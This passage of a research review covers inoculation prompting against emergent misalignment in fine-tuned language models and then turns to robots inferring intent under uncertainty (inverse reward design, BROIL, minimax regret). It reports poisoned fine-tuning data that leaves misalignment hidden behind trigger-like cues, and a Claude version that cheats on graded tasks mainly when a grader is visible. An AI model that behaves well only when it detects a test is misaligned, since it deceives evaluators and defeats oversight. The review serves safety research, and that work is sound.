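In a simple test, GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on answers to maths questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers alone picked up both habits. When the training examples began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterwards answered unrelated questions in English, often still in capitals. When they began with a sentence about capitals instead, the model dropped the capitals but often still answered in Spanish.

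For emergent misalignment, the sentence was "You are a malicious, evil assistant." It greatly reduced misaligned answers after training on insecure code and on examples of cheating at graded tasks. It also worked for a dataset in which the assistant only expresses unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. In each case the models kept the narrow behaviour they were trained on. Those trained on insecure code, for example, still wrote it.

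The content of the sentence matters. A sentence describing a model whose code often has a subtle error worked well, but a closely matched one about users often asking for code did not. In another test, Tan and colleagues first taught a model that Bob speaks Spanish and Alice writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then protected against learning Spanish about as well as a direct instruction did, although "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on learning to write in capitals.

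Tan and colleagues suggest that the sentence works by "explaining away" the malign intent that the model would otherwise infer from the examples. Adding it is like labelling every recording of the switch task "the drive needs both hands", so that the detour is no longer evidence of T.

They also describe the effect without mentioning intent. Training changes a network most where the network gave the training answer a low probability. Suppose a model gives an insecure answer a probability of 0.001, and training has to raise this to 0.9. The log-odds must rise by 9.1. If the added sentence alone brings the probability to 0.5, training has to raise the log-odds by only 2.2, which leaves much less pressure to change the model's behaviour everywhere.

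These descriptions are more similar than they appear, because under Bayes' rule, too, an observation that a learner fully expected doesn't change its beliefs. The results so far would be the same whether the model infers a purpose or simply assigns the answer a higher probability.

### Misalignment behind a cue

Tan and colleagues noticed that inoculated models could still become misaligned when a prompt mentioned what kind of code they write. Dubiński and colleagues tested this more widely, for inoculation and for other ways of reducing emergent misalignment. In each row below, the cue makes the test question resemble the training examples:

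| Training | Standard questions | With a cue | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes without fish | 0% | 8.7% | A question about a fishing trip |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary chat | Below 0.4% | 25.0% | A request to answer as a piece of Python code |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | Near 0% | 0.41% | The same Python format |
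| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% | A note about preparing a class |

The fish recipes are an example of a network choosing among explanations. Every fish dish in the set contained poison and no other dish did, so the examples ruled out "always be harmful" but left open how broadly the harmful behavior should apply. A person might conclude that it applies only to fish recipes, but the model also gave harmful advice about fishing trips and maritime business.

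To test inoculation, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on 90 answers that match Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless ones. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler in 31% of answers when the question used the same format as the 90 examples. They inoculated ten models with the sentence "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of answers when the prompt lacked that sentence, but the rate was close to 100% when the prompt included it. Some models also called themselves Hitler after "When roleplaying, be funny!", and even after "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

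The last result is the hardest to explain in terms of inferred purpose. If training had taught the model that the sentence excused the behaviour, the opposite instruction should suppress it. A prompt's resemblance to the training sentence seems to matter more than its meaning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found something similar with an invented word that marks unsafe training material. Negating the marked sentence, or replacing the word with English synonyms, often still produced misaligned answers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) adds that prompts bring back the behaviour most strongly when they put the network in an internal state close to the one the inoculation sentence produces.

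The wording of the sentence also matters, in ways that are hard to predict. A different inoculation sentence for the same dataset suppressed the Hitler answers in every model, and they returned only when the prompt closely resembled that sentence. Training on the model's own answers also helped GPT-4.1. When it was trained on false trivia answers it had written itself, the inoculation sentence brought out misaligned answers about 12% of the time, compared with about 22% when another model had written them, and related prompts no longer had any effect. The same change did little for Qwen3-32B.

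These limits matter in practice because Anthropic has used inoculation when training its own models. Dubiński and colleagues still consider such methods useful, since they reduce misalignment both with and without cues. The danger is that a developer mistakes a clean result on standard questions for proof that the behaviour is gone. Dubiński and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are small and artificial, so the percentages don't carry over to commercial systems.

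Reports of quick repairs need the same caution. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code, but they measured this without cues. *An Emergent Mirage* also reported that models recovered after a few good examples, but found that most of the recovery came from differences in answer length. Once the lengths matched, the models could repeatedly become misaligned and recover.

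### Accounts without intent

*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* offers a simpler explanation of emergent misalignment. A language model first learns to continue any kind of text, including vile text, and later training restrains it. The paper proposes that fine-tuning on insecure code damages this restraint, so the model returns to its default behaviour.

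The teaching control suggests that damage is not the whole explanation, because the same code should do about the same damage regardless of who asked for it. Wang and colleagues provide further evidence. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice, a version that had never had safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. But the version without safety training had still learned to act as an assistant, so the fine-tuning may have damaged other restraints.

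Zhang and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with the raw network from before it became an assistant. On their two larger sets of questions, the harmlessness scores of the raw and fine-tuned models had an average correlation of 0.3 and usually differed in level. Fine-tuned models therefore seem to keep some of the raw network's tendencies without simply reverting to it.

Another account is that fine-tuning shifts a network's internal representations of the training questions, and that its representations of other questions shift too if they are similar. Zhang and colleagues found moderate to high similarity between the two shifts. The network's response to each question before fine-tuning also predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmful its answers would be afterward.

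This account explains the cues well. A question in Python format resembles the coding examples, and one about a class resembles the teaching examples, so the behaviour appears there first. The account also fits the finding that opposite instructions set off the Hitler answers, since those instructions share most of their words with the original sentence. It explains less well why flawed code should shift a model towards praising dictators in particular, and the persona features help there. The accounts may well be compatible, because a network trained on human text could group situations partly by what the people in them are trying to do.

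Misaligned behaviour doesn't always spread so widely. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* discusses an August 2026 study by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic. They used rewards instead of example answers to train a version of Claude on the worst automatically graded tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model cheated on many kinds of graded tasks, but it still refused to help with a terrorist plot and behaved as well as the normal version when nothing suggested a test. When the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible, it did things it otherwise refused to do.

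The rewards were consistent with both "cheat whenever it helps" and "cheat when there is a grader", and the model's behaviour matched the second. GPT-4o generalised more broadly from insecure code, but the studies differ in the model, the training method and the kind of misconduct, so it is unclear which of these differences explains the narrower generalisation here. A safety test that did not resemble a graded task would have missed the cheating.

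## Acting while the intention is uncertain

A network trained by copying acts on whichever explanation its training favoured. A learner that keeps several explanations, with a probability for each, can also consider how bad each mistake would be, so acting on the most probable explanation is not always its best choice.

### How CERIL chose

In Katz's trials, CERIL arbitrarily picked one of the explanations with the fewest intentions and planned from it. If planning fails, it can try another explanation.

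Katz compares switching explanations to the backtracking that the planner already does within a single explanation. If the left arm can't reach a slot and the planner tries the right arm, the drive still ends up where the demonstrator wanted it, but switching to another explanation changes what the robot is trying to achieve. Whether the robot can carry out an explanation depends on its arms and the scene, which aren't evidence of what the demonstrator wanted. If something is covering the cabinet today, the robot can't act on explanation T, but that doesn't make it more likely that she meant S.

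CERIL nevertheless did very well in trials where the robot imitated each of the 11 dock and block demonstrations four times, starting from a different random arrangement each time. Katz inspected the plans by hand and judged all 44 correct, 32 for the dock and 12 for the blocks. The robot was less reliable at carrying them out. It failed to complete three of the dock trials, for example by dropping a drive while passing it between grippers, and completed 75% of the block trials.

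These trials did not test how CERIL handles doubt about intentions. In 20 of them, only one explanation with the fewest intentions remained. In the other 24, two remained, but Katz considered the difference between them inconsequential, so an arbitrary choice could do no harm.

### Weighing the cost of mistakes

Suppose the robot in the switch example holds the drive in one gripper and has the other free. Under S it would use the free gripper, and under T it would put the drive on the cabinet first. The demonstrator needed both hands, so the probability of S is still about 95%.

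Suppose also that if T is true, it is because a drive can be damaged unless it is resting on the cabinet when the switch changes. Acting on S would then cost 100. If S is true, acting on T wastes a few seconds, at a cost of 2. Asking the demonstrator costs 1, and the robot then does the right thing. These costs are invented, but they give a clear result:

| Action | Cost if S is true | Cost if T is true | Expected cost | Worst case |
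|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on S | 0 | 100 | 4.8 | 100 |
| Act on T | 2 | 0 | 1.9 | 2 |
| Ask first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The expected loss of a choice is the sum of its possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. Acting on the most probable explanation has the highest expected loss of the three choices, and asking has the lowest. If the loss from asking is 3 instead, the robot should act on T, even though T has only a 5% probability of being true.

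A worst-case rule selects the action whose highest possible cost is lowest, regardless of the probabilities. Here it selects the same actions as the expected-cost rule, asking if it costs 1 and acting on T if asking costs 3. But if asking costs 1, the expected-cost rule switches to acting on S once the probability of T falls below 1%, while the worst-case rule selects asking even when that probability is one in a million.

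A third rule minimises the largest regret. The costs in the table are already regrets, because the right action under each explanation costs nothing. Suppose that if T is true, the job costs an extra 120 whatever the robot does. Under the worst-case rule, the robot then acts on T, because that costs at most 120, compared with 121 for asking. Under the regret rule, the robot still asks, because adding the same 120 to every action doesn't change the regrets.

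This assumes the demonstrator's answer is right. If she misunderstands the question one time in five and the robot follows her answer, the expected loss from asking rises from 1 to about 2.3, and acting on T becomes the better choice.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) used a worst-case rule to handle hand-written reward functions. In its example, an engineer called Alice rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. She considers only grass and dirt, so her function gives lava an arbitrary score, and a robot that maximises the function may drive through lava.

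Their method treats Alice's function as evidence of what she wants, much like a demonstration. It assumes that

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward in the training scene)

where the expected true reward is what the robot would earn, by Alice's real standards, if it followed the function she wrote. The parameter β sets how good she is at designing rewards. A true reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it both fit her function equally well, because the training scene has no lava in it. The robot should therefore be unsure about lava but fairly sure about grass.

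In one version of the method, the robot plans a path through the training scene using Alice's function and records the average feature counts. It then runs maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning as if it had received β demonstrations with those counts.

To choose a path in a new scene, the robot samples reward functions from the resulting distribution, scores each path under all of them, and picks the path whose lowest score is highest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising expected reward would ignore the uncertainty, because it is the same as planning with the mean reward function. If the sampled scores for lava are good as often as they are bad, they cancel out, and the robot treats lava as harmless. The expected-cost rule in the switch example was cautious only because one mistake was much worse than the other.

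A worst-case rule also needs a reference point that scores zero under every reward function. Suppose that action A is worth 5 more than action B under nine sampled reward functions and 1 less under the tenth. If B is the reference point, the worst score for A is −1, so the robot picks B. If A is the reference point, the worst score for B is −5, so the robot picks A. The choice changes even though the differences in reward between A and B stay the same. In a preliminary comparison, the robot did best when the reference point was the average features from the training scene.

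The main experiments used simulated maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. Lava covered 5% of each test map. In the easier tests, the robot had a separate feature for each kind of terrain. In the harder ones, it received 50 numbers for each square and had no feature for lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot using their method entered lava squares substantially less often than one that took the written reward literally.

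All methods did worse when a program first classified each square as dirt, grass or target, because the program could mistake lava for the target. The tests also involved no human designers, so they don't show whether the formula describes the mistakes real designers make.

### Between the average and the worst case

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, proposed a compromise called BROIL. It starts with a probability distribution over reward functions, usually inferred from demonstrations, and looks for the policy that maximises

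λ × (average performance) + (1 − λ) × (average performance in the worst cases)

The user chooses λ, between 0 and 1, and how much of the distribution counts as the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. People in finance use the same measure of risk and call it conditional value at risk.

Unlike the strict worst case, this measure lets a remote possibility fade. The next table gives the cost of acting on S as T becomes less probable, while asking still costs 1:

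| Probability of T | Expected cost | Average of the worst 5% | Strict worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | 4.8 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 10 | 100 |
| One in a million | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 100 |

At 0.5%, the robot acts on S if λ is above about 0.95 and asks otherwise. At one in a million, it acts on S whatever λ is.

Brown and colleagues first tried BROIL on a factory machine that ages through four stages. At each stage, the owner can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing costs little on average but carries a small and growing risk of a very large bill. With λ at 1, the best policy never replaced parts. With λ at 0, it sometimes replaced them in the second and third stages and always replaced them in the fourth. Intermediate values gave up a little average performance for a large reduction in risk.

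The other experiment used one ambiguous demonstration, in which a demonstrator crossed a grid of white and red squares to an exit and stayed on white. This suggests that red is worse than white but doesn't show how much worse. The demonstrator also never entered the top right of the grid, where the shortest way out crosses red squares. Brown and colleagues sampled 2,000 reward functions that could explain the demonstration and compared the policies that different methods produced.

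Planning with the average reward function led the robot to take the shortcut. With λ at 0, BROIL's policy depended on how it measured performance. The robot avoided red completely when BROIL used regret relative to the demonstrator, but it crossed a single red square when BROIL used total reward, because some of the sampled reward functions also penalized white squares heavily, which made a long detour score badly. A developer who asks for the most cautious policy therefore also has to choose how to measure performance.

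Both forms of BROIL did better than maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning and an older worst-case method. Those methods try to match the demonstrator's average feature counts, which led to erratic policies that sometimes moved away from the exit or took a long time to reach it. However, Brown and colleagues scored every policy on the distribution of rewards inferred from the demonstration, which is the distribution BROIL optimises for. The comparison shows that BROIL handles uncertainty well when given such a distribution, but it doesn't test whether the distribution is accurate.

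When the set of states is known and finite, standard linear programming software can find the best policy, in a few hundred seconds on a laptop for thousands of states. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) adapts the method to continuous movements and to cases where the effects of a robot's actions aren't known in advance.

### Training against regret

Regret can also guide the training of a neural network without an explicit list of explanations. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated mouse that has to find cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese is in the top left corner, so a mouse that goes to that corner does almost as well as one that looks for cheese.

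Ordinary training maximises the average score over random mazes. If the cheese is away from its usual place in 1% of them and the highest score is 1, a mouse that ignores the cheese and goes to the usual place loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may therefore produce either this mouse or one that seeks the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this for any pair of goals that rarely conflict during training.

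Minimax-regret training adds an adversary that picks the mazes in which the current policy falls furthest short of the best possible score. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary moves the cheese away from the corner. A mouse that goes to the cheese in every maze has no regret, so the lowest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy within 0.01 of that minimum therefore scores at most 0.01 below the best possible in any mix of mazes the adversary could have chosen. This bound is the second theorem, which assumes that the adversary always finds the worst mazes.

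Real adversaries are less capable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training with two methods that store high-regret mazes; one of the methods also edits them. They used three tasks and varied the share of training mazes in which the intended and unintended goals required different behaviour.

In the corner task, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the mazes separated the goals, while all the regret-based methods produced the right one at 1%. In a second task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, ordinary training needed only about 1%. The best regret-based method, which was given the highest possible score for each maze, learned the right goal in all three tasks even when only one maze in 100,000 separated the goals.

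A program usually has to estimate that highest score, and the estimate caused a failure in the third task. The mouse had to collect keys and use them to open chests, and the wrong goal was to keep collecting keys. The program took the mouse's best score so far in a maze as the highest possible. The mouse seldom did well by chance in mazes with few chests, so its estimated regret there was small and the adversary neglected the mazes that mattered. The method that edited mazes did worse on this task than ordinary training.

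A more basic limit for learning from demonstration is that the approach assumes a reliable score for the true goal in every maze. If a trainer could score the robot's behaviour in the switch task with an empty hand, that score would already distinguish S from T. Minimax-regret training finds the scenes where feedback matters most, but someone still has to supply it.

### Deciding when the demonstrations suffice

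A robot that learns from one teacher at a time also has to decide when to stop asking for demonstrations. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose that it should stop when it is confident enough that its regret is small. They define regret as a fraction:

regret = (best possible reward − robot's reward) ÷ (best possible reward − reward for acting at random)

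A regret of 0 means the robot does as well as possible, and 1 means it does no better than chance. The robot doesn't know the true reward function, so it can't calculate its true regret. Instead, it samples many reward functions that could explain the demonstrations and calculates its regret under each. For 95% confidence, it checks whether the 95th percentile of these regrets is below the user's limit.

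A small sample could make the robot overconfident, so the method raises the cut-off. With 100 samples, the 95th percentile is the sixth-largest regret, but the robot uses the second-largest.

In a simulated five-by-five grid, this bound on regret started high and fell close to zero within five or six demonstrations. It was correct in almost all the test grids. Trinh and colleagues report that robots needed fewer demonstrations when they could request them from particular starting states. In a study with human teachers, the robots reached the performance that users wanted without too many demonstrations, and the demonstrations didn't have to be perfect.

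However, a percentile can leave out a rare disaster. In the switch example, S has a probability of just over 95%. A robot that knew this exactly and required 95% confidence would act on S, even though that choice has the highest expected loss. If it required 99% confidence, it would ask for another demonstration. The required confidence must therefore depend on how harmful a mistake would be.

Trinh and colleagues compared their rule with two simpler ones. The first stops when new demonstrations no longer change the robot's policy, and the second stops when the policy correctly predicts demonstrations the robot has set aside. Both would fail if a technician kept recording the switch task with the drive in both hands. The policy would stop changing and would predict every new recording, even though these recordings can't distinguish S from T.

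The number of demonstrations is therefore a poor guide to whether they suffice. The system in *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (2026), which learns logical rules for a task, needed 243 demonstrations on average to satisfy every goal and recover the intended rules. When the researchers chose more informative demonstrations by hand, 77 were enough. These totals count individual positive and negative examples, and one recording can supply several.

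### Too much caution or too many questions

A worst-case rule can make a robot useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot avoids anything unfamiliar, including a pot of gold, and Brown and colleagues mention a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway. BROIL lets the user set the amount of caution, which is reasonable if the user knows how serious mistakes would be. In the switch example, if the damage to the drive has a cost of 20 instead of 100, the expected cost of acting on S falls to about 0.95, and asking is no longer worthwhile. A developer who can't say whether the damage is nearer to 20 or 100 should probably have the robot ask, because the expected cost of asking is only slightly higher than that of acting if the damage is 20, and much lower if it is 100.

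Asking can also become a nuisance. A technician who has to answer a question before every switch will soon stop reading the questions. But a robot can reuse an answer, so the cost of one question should be compared with the cost of all the mistakes it prevents. When asking costs 3, acting on T is better for a single job. Over two jobs, acting on T costs 3.8 on average, so asking once and remembering the answer is better. Questions are hardest to justify for tasks that the robot will do only once.

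### Intentions with no probability

The most serious objection is that all these calculations cover only the intentions the learner considers possible. An explanation with a prior probability of zero keeps a posterior of zero whatever the demonstrator does. The worst case is therefore the worst only among the intentions considered, and a bound on regret can be close to zero while the robot's true regret is large.

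In an example Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give from their own method, the robot receives the colour of each square as red, green and blue values, and probably no weighted sum of those values would express what Alice wants. The robot would still calculate a distribution over such sums and plan cautiously within it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which builds on this method, makes only one assumption about the possible true rewards, which is that the robot has a prior over them and can approximately compute a posterior. A robot can satisfy that assumption even if its list of possible rewards omits the true one. Brown and colleagues write that BROIL "does not guarantee safety".

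Part of the remedy is to notice when the list of explanations looks incomplete. If every explanation gives the demonstration a very low likelihood, the demonstrator probably wanted something else. This check would miss a case like the switch example, where S and T both predict the recording well but the true reason could still be a third one.

The learner can also reserve some probability for "none of these", but it can't plan for an intention it can't describe, so it needs a default action. One option from inverse reward design is to give the robot's starting state the same score under every reward function. The robot then tends to stay where it is when the sampled functions disagree widely about everything else. Staying put is usually safe at a docking station but not on a motorway, so the developer has to choose a default for each kind of work.
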